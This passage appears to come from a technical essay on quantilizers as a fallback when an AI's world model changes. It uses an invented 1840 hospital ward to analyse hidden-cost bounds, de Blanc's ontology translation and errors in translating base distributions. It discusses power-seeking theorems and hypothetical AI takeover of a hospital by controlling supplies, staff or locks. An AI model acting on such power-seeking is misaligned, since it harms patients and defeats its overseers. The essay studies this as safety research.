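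Even an arbitrary leftover ranking can bias a quantilizer systematically. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, this is because a quantilizer can be steered towards almost any outcome by changing its utility function. Take any utility function and all the versions of it that assign the same scores to different outcomes. If one group of outcomes is larger than another in a precise sense, at least as many versions lead the quantilizer to favour the larger group as the smaller. For example, an agent playing Pac-Man can reach more outcomes by staying alive, so most ways of scoring those outcomes lead it to stay alive, even if it is trying to minimize its score. An arbitrary utility function would likewise tend to favour actions that keep many options open, including acquiring power.

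The theorem for quantilizers assumes that γ gives every option the same probability, but a physician's options are far from equally likely. Physicians seldom try to take over hospitals, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most ten times as often. Takeover is a more serious worry when γ is broad or q is tiny.

### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey put the question of when quantilizing is worthwhile into a general form, which he called the robust reward problem. It has four parts:

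- a set of actions;
- an explicit reward, which is U;
- a distribution over actions taken from human demonstrations, which is γ;
- a set of possible implicit rewards, functions giving whatever good or harm U leaves out.

An action's true performance is its explicit reward plus its implicit reward. The agent doesn't know which implicit reward is the real one, but it knows that the demonstrations are "k-adequate", meaning the average implicit reward under γ is no lower than −k. Without such a condition, no strategy could guarantee anything, because the real implicit reward might be very negative for whatever the agent did.

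The agent chooses a strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A hypothetical adversary then picks the worst implicit reward that the set and the k-adequacy condition allow. The best strategy has the highest average performance under the reward the adversary picks in response. Carey's results depend on how large the unlisted good and harm can be.

| What U may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
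|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, no benefit | Quantilizer | Quantilizer's average U − k/q |
| Harm of any size, benefit up to b | Quantilizer | Quantilizer's average U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Harm up to H, benefit of any size | Imitation or maximizing, whichever guarantees more | Larger of (average U under γ − k) and (highest U − H) |
| Harm and benefit of any size | Imitation | Average U under γ − k |

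If both good and harm are unlimited, the adversary can exploit any strategy other than imitation, because such a strategy must choose some action more often than γ does and another less often. On the ward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 doubles the physician's rate for the purge and never prescribes rest. The adversary picks a number x, then adds a harm of 100x to the purge and a benefit of 2.5x to rest. Under γ, the added harm is 0.01 × 100x and the added benefit is 0.40 × 2.5x. These cancel, so the demonstrations look as good as before. The quantilizer gets 2x of the harm and none of the benefit, and the adversary can make x as large as it likes.

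When harm has a ceiling, Carey's proof splits any strategy into a part that copies γ and a remainder. The adversary can limit the copying part to at most imitation's guarantee and the remainder to at most the maximizer's. The strategy's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of those two, so no mixture beats the better of pure imitation and pure maximization.

The first two rows don't determine q, and the best q may be 1. Lowering q from 1, which is imitation, improves the guarantee only if the average U rises by more than k(1/q − 1), the increase in the bound. For the patient in pain, the gain at q = 0.5 is 0.13 and the increase is 0.1, so quantilizing is better. In the original ward table, the gain is 1.64 and the increase is 1.69, so imitation is slightly better. If U is the same for every action, the gain is zero at every q, so imitation gives the best available guarantee whenever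 k is above zero. A quantilizer already imitates in this case if it breaks ties in proportion to γ.

### Which class fits a lost value term?

If a lost term was scored from 0 to 1 and harm is measured as the shortfall from its maximum, the harm is at most 1 and there is no hidden benefit. The term therefore fits both the row for harm without benefit and the row for limited harm. The guarantees for the quantilizer and the maximizer both hold. The proofs that no other strategy does better don't carry over, because they need an adversary that can put unlimited harm on one action. To put all of k = 0.1 on an action with probability 0.01, the adversary would need a harm of 10, which is above the limit of 1.

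This is why, in the table for the patient in pain, the maximizer's guaranteed total of 1.00 is higher than the 0.90 for q = 0.1. Once q reaches k, lowering it further can't make the worst case for the lost term any worse, so a designer considering only that term might as well maximize pain relief.

Relying on the ceiling would be a bad idea, because it covers only the lost term. U already left things out before the world model changed, such as the patient's chance of being poisoned, and those may have no ceiling. The average hidden cost is the sum of the averages for the old omissions and the lost term, so the bound becomes (k for the old omissions + k for the lost term)/q. On balance, the row for harm without benefit describes the situation best, with a larger k than before. But if ordinary practice could bring about large good effects of the lost value that U never mentions, the row with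 no limits applies, and only imitation has a guarantee.

Pärnpuu's example of the missing sister suggests that an empty term may leave nothing of value behind, contrary to the assumption above. No search for her is more successful than any other, so the lost term's hidden cost is zero for every action. An agent with other aims could pursue them as if the term had never been in its goal. The balance of humours is different because the health behind it is real and varies from one treatment to another.

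The AI cannot tell these situations apart by looking at U, which returns nothing in both. It would have to know why people put the term there. Until they tell it, treating the lost term as a hidden cost is the more careful assumption. In the table, an AI that keeps q = 0.5 to protect health gives up 0.34 of pain relief compared with a maximizer. If it maximized and health did matter, it would lose 0.55 of health. These figures are invented, and a steeper score for pain could reverse the comparison.

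k is also hard to find. The 0.1 in the example is the physician's average shortfall in health, which nobody can measure before deciding what health means, and for an empty term there may be no agreed replacement to measure. The difficulty is smaller when all of U is gone, because the AI then imitates whether or not there was a value behind the term, and it needs no estimate of k.

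## Can human-like actions described in the old world model still be trusted?

Once U is gone, a quantilizer that splits ties in proportion to γ copies the people γ describes, so its safety depends entirely on γ. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such "trusted" distributions come from but do not answer. A designer needs grounds for believing that k is small, and on the ward in 1840 those grounds came from a medical theory that the AI has since abandoned.

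The old medicine can affect γ in several ways. The description of an action may contain a failed term, as in "bleed until the humours balance". The description may be sound, but the probabilities may reflect the habits of people who believed in humours. Or the builders may have used the old model to judge that these actions were safe. One ward book can have all of these faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

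### "Bleed until the humours balance"

Suppose the entry for heavy bleeding reads "bleed until the humours balance". Its probability under γ is still 0.10, but nobody can say what counts as doing it. The physician must have stopped at some sign, perhaps when the patient felt faint. An AI that follows the words alone would wait for a balance its model cannot represent, and might never stop bleeding the patient.

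The quantilizer's guarantee fails when a description in the old world model no longer picks out a definite action. The proof multiplies each action's probability by its hidden cost, and a description that picks out no definite action has no definite cost, so the average cost k is undefined.

Many entries are still usable. "Gave a purge to draw off black bile" describes an action and a reason for it, and the action is still clear without the reason. The failed term matters when it determines when the physician stops, how much he gives, or which patients he treats. If the ward book lists one set of habits for "sanguine" patients and another for "phlegmatic" ones, the AI can't tell which set applies to the patient in front of it, even if every treatment is clear.

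A designer could delete the unusable entries and scale up the rest. If the deleted entries had total probability d, each remaining entry becomes 1/(1 − d) times likelier, and the bound becomes k/(q(1 − d)), where k now counts only the harm from the remaining entries. Deleting one entry with probability 0.10 raises the bound by a ninth. If nine tenths of the physician's practice is written in terms of humours, deleting it raises the bound by a factor of ten, the same as using a quantile of 0.1. Rewriting the entries in the terms of the new model would avoid this increase, but translation has its own difficulties.

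A term in a description can also turn out to cover two different things. A few physicians of the time had tried transfusion, and "give blood from a healthy donor" was a single action to them. Once the AI discovers blood groups, that entry in γ covers two actions, one of which can kill the patient. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes transfusion at most ten times likelier than it is under γ. The same bound holds for the dangerous kind if the AI picks donors as the physician did, without regard to blood group. But if one donor in three is incompatible, the AI could choose only incompatible donors and make the dangerous kind thirty times likelier. The quantile limits which entry the AI chooses but not how it carries out that entry, so a γ with coarse entries gives less protection than one with detailed entries.

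### Habits learned from a false theory

Now suppose the book describes treatments in terms that still refer to something, such as the number of ounces of blood taken from a particular vein. The physician chose mild bleeding in 19 per cent of cases because he believed his patients had too much blood, and he would have chosen it less often without that belief.

The k/q bound does not depend on the physician's reasons. If he prescribed rest because he thought it cooled the yellow bile, his patients still got rest. A false belief behind a habit is therefore not enough to disqualify the habit, but it does remove one reason to think the habit safe. Whether to trust the habit then depends on whether there were other reasons, such as a long record of patients who did well.

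False beliefs are a bigger problem for Carey's argument that k is small, because it covers only what a teacher knows but forgets to write down. The physician who bleeds a weak patient doesn't know that bleeding is harmful, so the mistake appears in both his instructions to the AI and his demonstrations. Because he believes the theory of humours, U scores bleeding highly and γ also contains a good deal of it.

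### When the safety estimate was wrong

The builders set the hidden cost of mild bleeding at 1 and of heavy bleeding at 5. Suppose the AI now understands what blood does and works out that the true figures are 3 and 10, while the other costs stay the same. The physician's average hidden cost is then 0.19 × 3 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.57, rather than the 1.69 the builders calculated.

| Agent | Bound the builders relied on | Actual expected hidden cost | Correct bound |
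|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 1.69 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 3.38 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

The theorem holds in every row, since the actual cost never exceeds the correct bound. But the cost does exceed the bound the builders relied on, because they used the wrong k. The quantilizer had been doing this much harm on the ward from the start, and the new model only showed that the builders' reason for accepting it was mistaken.

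The builders underestimated k by 0.88. The bound is calculated by dividing k by q, so it was too low by 0.88 under imitation, 1.76 at q = 0.5, and 8.8 at q = 0.1.

The mistakes also fell on the treatments that U ranks near the top, as one would expect, because the theory that made bleeding look effective also made it look safe. For example, a physician could take faintness as a sign that bleeding was working. If the builders had misjudged rest and fresh air instead, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have done no extra harm, because it never chooses either. The bound already allows for the worst case, but when U and the estimate of k share a source of error, the actual harm is likely to be close to the bound.

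Correcting k by counting deaths gives only a lower limit, and the guarantee needs an upper limit. The AI can count the deaths that follow each treatment, because its new model predicts the effects of bleeding better than the old one did and "death" still means what it meant before. But U leaves out other harms too, and a count of deaths doesn't include them.

### Hand-washing

The new model includes infection, so the AI can predict that washing its hands between patients would save lives. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. But the careful physician of 1840 never washes his hands between patients, so this action has probability zero under γ. A quantilizer takes an action with probability at most γ(a)/q, so the AI will never wash its hands, however small q is.

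The same rule excludes the dangerous actions that the new model lets the AI think of, such as infecting healthy patients to study how a disease spreads, or dosing the whole ward with a poison that kills the organisms it sees under the microscope. These actions, like hand-washing, are missing from the record and so have zero probability under γ. A quantilizer therefore can't allow hand-washing while excluding them.

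Someone could add hand-washing to γ, but the old k doesn't account for its cost, so someone would have to guarantee a limit on it. If hand-washing gets a probability of 0.01 and the other entries shrink to make room, the new average cost is 0.99 × 2.57 plus 0.01 times the cost of hand-washing. If a physician can guarantee that hand-washing costs at most 1, the average falls slightly, to at most about 2.55. If the lowest limit anyone can guarantee is 100, the average could be as high as 3.54. The guarantee should not come from the AI alone, or the AI could add any action it liked.

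In practice, γ may give hand-washing a tiny probability instead of zero, since physicians do sometimes wash blood off their hands. If that probability is one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises it to at most one in a hundred thousand, which would make little difference to the patients.

### Describing actions as movements

One way to avoid the old vocabulary is to define γ over the AI's motor signals or, for an AI that works at a computer, over keystrokes. De Blanc treats an agent's possible motor and sensor signals as fixed properties of its body, which every world model it adopts must share. A γ over motor signals would therefore keep the same form when the AI drops humours from its world model. "Bleed until the humours balance" would be recorded as how the physician's hand moved and when it stopped.

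This also loosens the zero-probability rule. Hand-washing consists of reaching, dipping and rubbing, all of which physicians do. If γ gives each movement a probability based on the few movements before it, hand-washing gets some small probability. But so does smothering a patient with a pillow, which also consists of ordinary movements. If γ instead covers only whole sequences that someone has recorded, smothering is excluded again, but so is nearly everything else, because no one moves in exactly the same way twice. A statistical imitator is therefore needed to generalise from the record.

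Defining actions as movements doesn't help with the other faults. The movements are still those of a man who believed in humours, and heavy bleeding has a cost of 10 however one describes it. To estimate k for a sequence of motor signals, the designer has to predict what the sequence does to the patient, which requires a world model.

The list of signals may also change. De Blanc leaves open what to do when somebody replaces an agent's sensors or motors. If the ward's AI gets a new arm, the old γ contains no habits for it. A software change can cause a related problem with keystrokes, because the keys that used to order broth may now order something else. γ then stays the same while the cost of each entry changes.

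Demski and Garrabrant raise a deeper difficulty, arguing that an agent that is part of the world it acts on lacks well-defined input and output channels, partly because the world may contain copies of it. Suppose the AI learns that another hospital runs the same program, which makes the same choices in the same circumstances. If the AI decides to bleed a patient, it can infer that a second patient is being bled elsewhere, and it is no longer obvious whether the cost of the decision covers one patient or two. So what the agent's outputs amount to depends partly on its world model, even when the signals do not change.

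### Physicians who know and physicians who don't

After the discovery, the AI could copy either what physicians did before anyone knew about infection or what they would do if they knew. The probabilities below for informed physicians are invented, like the others.

| Treatment | Hidden cost | Uninformed physician | Informed physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested purge | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Heavy bleeding | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
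| Mild bleeding | 3 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Fresh air | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rest | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Rest, with washed hands | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average hidden cost, k | | 2.57 | 1.25 |

On these figures, the informed physician does about half as much harm, and his γ includes hand-washing. But years of records show what uninformed physicians did and what happened to their patients, and no such records exist yet for informed ones. People who have just learned that their medicine was wrong may also start to experiment. If informed physicians gave the untested purge in more than about 2.3 per cent of cases and otherwise behaved as in the table, they would do more harm than the uninformed.

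On the night of the discovery, there may be no informed physicians, because only the AI knows. It would then have to predict what physicians would do if somebody told them, which depends on how they are told. Demski and Garrabrant compare a smart AI helping people to an adult helping a toddler whose picture of the world makes no sense. The adult may notice that the toddler can seem to want almost anything, depending on how the questions are asked. An AI that decides how to explain infection to its imagined physicians has a similar influence over their answers, and so over its own base distribution.

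De Blanc points out that people go through ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values. The informed physicians would be in the middle of such a crisis, trying to work out what medicine is for if it does not balance humours. By the time they agree well enough to provide a stable γ, they may also be able to tell the AI what its goal should have meant, in which case it would have little need for a fallback.

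This favours the uninformed physician in the short run, but the AI would go on bleeding 29 per cent of its patients even though its new model shows that bleeding harms them. One remedy is to let it strike out entries that the new model shows to be deadly, because "death" still refers to something in that model. Striking out the purge and both kinds of bleeding removes 0.30 of the probability, so each remaining entry becomes at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as likely, and any unnoticed harm from rest or fresh air rises by at most the same factor. The designer can also cap the share of the probability that the AI may strike out. A cap of one half limits the factor to 2, even if the AI misjudges which entries are deadly.

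If both distributions are available and the designer doesn't know which to trust, the AI can take the smaller of the two probabilities for each treatment. In the table these add up to 0.70, so the AI divides each by 0.70 to get a proper distribution. No treatment is then more than 1.43 times likelier than it is with either kind of physician, so the expected hidden cost is at most 1.43 times the smaller k, whichever that turns out to be. Here it is 1.79. However, the AI still never washes its hands, because uninformed physicians don't. Mixing the two groups half and half would include hand-washing, but it would also include half the harm of whichever group is worse.

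### Ordinary actions with very large effects

According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The large, distant consequences that cause this are usually called butterfly effects. A change of world model can reveal such effects. In the old medicine, the order in which the physician visited the beds didn't matter. In the new one, a woman in labour may die if the physician comes to her straight from a fever patient, but live if she is seen first.

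Suppose U includes these effects. The treatments in the ward table differ by at most 8 points, so if the order of visits can add or subtract 1,000 points, it determines nearly the whole ranking. The AI then uses its quantile to choose a good order, and picks treatments at roughly the physician's own rates. That would be excellent if the AI's predictions about infection are right. But if the large effects are guesses, such as what a casual remark will have led to in thirty years, the ranking is mostly noise, and the quantilizer gives up some of its safety for no benefit.

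If U leaves these effects out, they belong to the hidden cost. Suppose one round in fifty carries an infection to a patient who dies, at a cost of 200. This adds 4 to k, which rises to 6.57, and the bound at q = 0.1 rises to 65.7. The actual harm may be much smaller. If the order of visits is unrelated to U, the AI makes the fatal round one time in fifty at any quantile, which adds 4 to the expected cost, not the 40 added to the bound. The designer can count on this only if they know that the two are unrelated. If a lucky order can also do great good that U doesn't count, the hidden effects are large in both directions, and only imitation has a guarantee.

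### Replacing γ with a uniform distribution

A designer who no longer trusts the old γ may want to replace it with a neutral distribution that gives the same probability to every action the new model lists. Turner's theorem on power-seeking fits a physician's habits poorly, but it applies directly to a uniform base, because the quantilizer in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* samples from one.

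The Pac-Man example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* has three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and a maximizer dies under two of them. A quantilizer with a uniform base does the same at q = 1/3, because it keeps only the best ending. At q = 2/3, it keeps the best two and picks either with equal probability, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. At q = 1, it ignores the scores and dies a third of the time.

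Averaged over the six assignments, the chance of dying is one third at every quantile. Milder optimization doesn't reduce the tendency to survive, because it comes from the number of endings. Turner and his co-author, Prasad Tadepalli, similarly include picking an ending at random among the rules with this tendency. Keeping options open is harmless in Pac-Man, but an AI on a ward could do it by controlling the supplies, the staff or the locks.

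A uniform distribution is also less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the world model divides up the actions. If the new model lists rest as one action and reorganising the hospital as a thousand, the AI will nearly always reorganise the hospital. Every probability in a uniform distribution depends on the model's list of actions and changes whenever the AI revises that list, whereas the old γ depended on a world model only through the humours.

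Turner and Tadepalli contrast these rules with one that makes the same choice whatever its settings, and so cannot be redirected. A γ based on a physician's routine is fairly close to that, because it keeps attempts to take over the hospital rare whatever U is. The physician's reasons for not attempting a takeover had little to do with humours, so the rarity of such attempts in the old γ is still good evidence after the theory is abandoned.

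## Can the old base distribution be translated into the new world model?

A uniform distribution discards the most useful part of the old γ, its record of what careful people did and what they almost never did. A designer would rather keep that record and translate it into the new world model. Entries that record movements can stay as they are, but entries that describe actions in the old terms need translating, and a mistake in translating them multiplies the bound on hidden cost.

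De Blanc's method for translating goals is the natural place to start, although it was not meant for distributions over actions.

### De Blanc's pair of maps

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent outputs one symbol from a fixed motor alphabet, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives one symbol from a fixed sensor alphabet. The probabilities of the new state depend on the motor symbol and the previous state, while those of the sensor symbol depend only on the new state. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities Tˣ for each motor symbol x and a single table of observation probabilities A.

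De Blanc looks for a stochastic map φ from the new model O₁ back to the old model O₀, where U is defined. The map assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the utility of the new state is the average of U over that distribution.

The map φ should depend on how the models behave, not on their state labels. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so.

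To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ though it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict what motor symbol x does in a state of the new model, the agent can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the old table T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new table T₁ˣ gives directly. Likewise, applying φ and then the old observation table should give nearly the same result as the new observation table. Both comparisons should also work in the opposite direction.

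De Blanc measures closeness by KL divergence, one state at a time, and treats each model's own table as the truth and the detour through the other model as the approximation. The two maps minimize the sum

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula in his paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, where the dimensions of the tables do not fit. His description in words matches the version above.)

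### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allowed that, at a stretch, it might stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

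His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the sum, a procedure called hill-climbing. It ended at several different local optima, where no small change helps even if a better solution exists elsewhere. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

| Cell in the five-cell corridor | Cell in the four-cell corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
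| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

This map assigns utility 1 to the right end of the new corridor and 0 to every other cell, so the goal carries over correctly.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is true at the ends of the corridor but overstated for the middle. An agent in cell 3 of the five, translated into the four-cell model and back, returns to cell 3 only 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise nearly always lands next to it. Predictions are recovered even less well. In the five-cell model, a step left from cell 3 always leads to cell 2. Predicting the same step through the four-cell model puts the agent at the left end with probability 0.51, in cell 2 with probability 0.35, and still in cell 3 with probability 0.13. The goal still carries over because it concerns the end of the corridor, which the agent can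 see in both models.

### How far the method reaches

De Blanc called his method computationally intractable for large models. Each map has a probability for every pairing of an old state with a new one, so if both models have a thousand states, the map in each direction needs a million probabilities. He left it to others to handle continuous models and models with different time steps.

In a discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* on the forum site GreaterWrong, one commenter thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", since changing one's ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen KL divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution one treats as the truth. The paper doesn't answer that question. KL divergence is infinite if the approximation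 rules out something that can happen, so the method chooses a map with almost any other error over one that does this. It penalizes an approximation less for allowing things that cannot happen, such as the jump from cell 3 to the left end.

Another critic objected that an agent should rarely have to construct φ, because the evidence that persuades it to change models usually shows how the two are related. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities as well as a new limit on them. The critic's main objection was that the translated utility may not be what anyone wants. Suppose the agent's world is a line of ten positions, each worth more than the last, and it finds that there are really a hundred. If φ maps each group of ten new positions to one old position, every position in a group has the same utility. The agent then has no reason to move within a group,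 although it plainly should keep going. The critic would consider every utility function whose average over each group equals the old utility, and choose the one that scores best on smoothness, symmetry and simplicity. The designer would have to supply these preferences about utility functions, and the critic admitted that naming them does not tell anyone how to construct them.

A commenter replied that φ is stochastic, so the new utility is an average and can change gradually. In the corridor, for example, if the four old cells had scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new cells would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But this reply answers the staircase example only where φ is smooth, and de Blanc's sum has no term that rewards smoothness.

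Hill-climbing always returns some map, which would be a problem on the ward. It would map a patient with an infected wound to whichever humoral state best predicts what happens next, perhaps "too much blood". The AI could then compute U again and would return to balancing humours. The only sign of a problem would be a large minimized sum, and de Blanc doesn't say how large it must be for an agent to conclude that a term has no translation.

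### From goals to actions

Translating a utility function and translating a base distribution require mappings in opposite directions. To score a new state, the agent uses φ to look up the old states it corresponds to. To translate γ, the designer has to divide each old action's probability among the new actions. Mapping new terms to old ones is often easy because it only involves addition. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation" as a linear function that turns one model's numerical description into another's. For example, such a function can add counts of typhus and typhoid cases to get a count of "fever" cases, but the two counts can't be recovered from their sum.

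Motor-level actions avoid the difficulty. In the corridor, "left" and "right" are the same symbols in both models. If people pressed "right" 70 per cent of the time, that figure stays the same whether the corridor has four cells or five.

Suppose an entry in γ reads "walk to the third cell". The agent needs to know which of the five new cells that means. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ maps the old third cell to the new fourth with probability 0.715 and to the new third with probability 0.283. These probabilities come from matching the two models' predictions, not from how often anybody stood in either cell, which is what γ is supposed to record.

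Translating habits that depend on the situation requires the state map as well, even when the actions are movements. Suppose the physician bled 30 per cent of "sanguine" patients heavily, but only 3 per cent of "phlegmatic" ones. If φ classifies a patient he would have called phlegmatic as sanguine, the AI is ten times as likely as the physician to bleed that patient heavily. If φ gives each type a probability of one half, the AI averages the two rates and is 5.5 times as likely to do so.

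Researchers on causal abstraction, who relate a detailed causal model to a coarser one, also found that they needed two maps. In *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a function τ links the variables of the two models but doesn't guarantee any connection between their predictions. Stricter definitions add a second function, ω, to link the interventions, meaning the ways an agent can act on each model. The aim, as in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), is interventional consistency, which roughly means that acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting. Even this is hard to achieve. For example, *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a case in which a standard kind of abstraction turns a model that is right about interventions into one that is not.

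### The price of a translation error

Let the correct distribution be how often people really took each action that the new model distinguishes, whatever they called it. Suppose the translated distribution never gives an action more than λ times its correct probability. A quantilizer that samples from the translation then chooses an action with at most λ/q times the correct probability, and summing the hidden costs as before gives

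expected hidden cost ≤ λk/q,

where k is the average hidden cost under the correct distribution. This bound is an inference from the proof of the k/q bound, and not one of Carey's theorems.

λ is at least 1, because both distributions add up to 1, and it equals 1 only if the translation is perfect. Only overstatements count towards it. A translation that gives a safe action too little probability makes the AI less useful, but does harm only through the probability it hands to other actions. If the translation gives any probability to an action that people never took, no finite λ exists and the harm can be unlimited.

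A translation error affects the bound in the same way as a smaller q. With λ = 5, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a bound of 10k, the same as one with q = 0.1 and a perfect translation. A designer who knows λ can compensate by multiplying q by λ, but only if the result is at most 1. Even imitation (q = 1) has a bound of λk. MIRI warned that quantilizers depend strongly on how designers specify γ, and λ measures one part of that dependence.

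### A remedy that was two substances

Suppose the ward book lists a grey powder, which the physician gave in 10 per cent of cases. The AI's new chemistry shows that apothecaries sold two substances under that name. One is harmless and the other does 100 units of hidden harm. Apothecaries seldom stocked the harmful one, so the patient got it in only 1 per cent of grey powder cases. The ward book doesn't record which substance the patient got. To keep the sums simple, suppose no other treatment does hidden harm.

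The correct probability of the dangerous powder is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, so k is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. At q = 0.1 the bound is 1.

The translator, who knows only that there are two powders, splits the old probability equally between them. This gives the dangerous powder probability 0.05 instead of 0.001, so λ = 50 and the bound at q = 0.1 rises from 1 to 50.

The actual harm can reach this figure. The old U can't tell the powders apart, so if grey powder had the highest score, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give it to every patient, and half of them would get the dangerous kind. The expected hidden cost per patient would be 50, compared with 1 under the correct translation. Under imitation, the even split raises the expected cost from 0.1 to 5. Yet the translated distribution differs from the correct one by only about 0.16 nats of KL divergence, which is an average and so largely hides one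 badly wrong entry.

An even split is often a sensible default for utilities, as in the middle of de Blanc's corridor, but for probabilities it is a guess about how people behaved. If the dangerous powder had made up one case in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, λ would have been 500.

A cautious translator has several alternatives. The last column of the table gives the expected hidden cost at q = 0.1 if U ranks the dangerous powder first.

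| Translation | Probability of dangerous powder | Probability of harmless powder | λ | Bound λk/q | Worst actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.001 | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even split | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Drop grey powder | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Keep only the harmless powder | 0 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Smaller of two guesses, rescaled | 0.00105 | 0.0526 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

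Dropping any entry of this size raises the bound by a factor of 1/0.9, about 1.11. Guessing how to divide the grey powder therefore gives a better guarantee only if the guess overstates no action's probability by more than about 11 per cent, and very few guesses are that good. But if the entry is dropped, patients lose a harmless remedy that may have been useful.

Keeping only the harmless powder looks best in the table, but it depends on the AI being right that the powder is harmless, including in ways that U and the new model leave out, and on people having used it often. If 99 per cent of the grey powder had been the dangerous kind, giving the whole 0.10 to the other kind would have meant λ = 100, and the long record of patients would have been almost no evidence about whether that kind was safe.

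The last row is for a translator with two candidate translations, one with the dangerous powder at 1 per cent and the other with it at 50 per cent. As with the informed and uninformed physicians, the translator takes the smaller probability for each action and rescales the total, here 0.951, to 1. If either candidate is correct, λ is at most 1/0.951. More candidates make the method more cautious. If the share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the smaller probability is zero for both powders, and the method drops the entry. Evidence can narrow that range. For example, if an apothecary's order book showed that the dangerous powder never made up more than 2 per cent of sales, the translator could keep nearly all of the harmless one.

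The AI could also leave the entry untranslated and take the powder from the same jar as the physician, without checking which kind it is. It would then give the dangerous powder in 1 per cent of cases, because the apothecary's stock would determine which kind it gave, and λ would be 1. This works only while the apothecary keeps buying from the same suppliers. It also requires the AI to ignore a test that would protect the patient from the dangerous powder, which is hard to defend once anyone knows how to do it.

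### Which terms can be relied on to translate?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that can help a designer tell in advance which entries are safe to carry over. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables. Once you know the value of either agent's hidden variable, one observable must give you no further information about the other. Under that condition, the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's variable, whatever that variable is, if and only if each observable alone is enough to work out the first agent's variable. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

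Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and distant portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. This is some reason to think that de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent could find temperature again in its quantum model. On the ward, a thermometer in the mouth and one under the arm both reveal a patient's temperature, so an entry such as "give water when the patient is hot" should survive the change. "When the humours are out of balance" fails the test, since no single sign was enough to work out the balance. The theorem also assumes that the two models make the same predictions about the observables, but the AI changed models because the new one predicted better. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find out which variables correspond.

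Work on transferring policies, which are rules for choosing actions in each state, deals with actions directly. *ExTra* (2019) describes a 2010 algorithm by Castro and Precup that matches each state in a new environment to one in an old environment, then picks the new action that behaves most like the best old one. Earlier comparisons had matched actions by name. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) objects that actions with the same label can do very different things in different states, so relying on motor symbols also calls for caution.

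*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) bounds the loss from such a transfer. It defines a distance between states in different models, which is small if every action brings a similar reward in both states and leads to similar states. An agent in the new model uses a map f to find the matching old state and acts as the old policy would there. If the two models have different sets of actions, the agent also needs a map g from old actions to new ones. The loss compared with the best possible policy is at most a multiple of the largest distance between matched states, plus a multiple of the policy's loss in the old model. If each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the multiples are 20 and 19. The bound held in tests on small random models with 20 states and 5 actions, while one based on other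 researchers' earlier measure did not. The same researchers extended the analysis in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

For a fallback, this kind of result has two weaknesses. It bounds the loss of value but not λ, so a rare action can become common if that doesn't change the reward. It also requires a reward in both models, but the fallback exists because the goal has no value in the new one. A designer could get round the second weakness by basing the reward on something both models contain, such as a patient's death. The distance for bleeding would then be large, because the old model predicts that bled patients recover and the new one predicts that more of them die. Since Tao and colleagues also define the distance for single pairs of actions, the designer could use it to pick out the entries to check more closely before carrying them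 over.

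## Does learning the base distribution from human behaviour avoid the problem?

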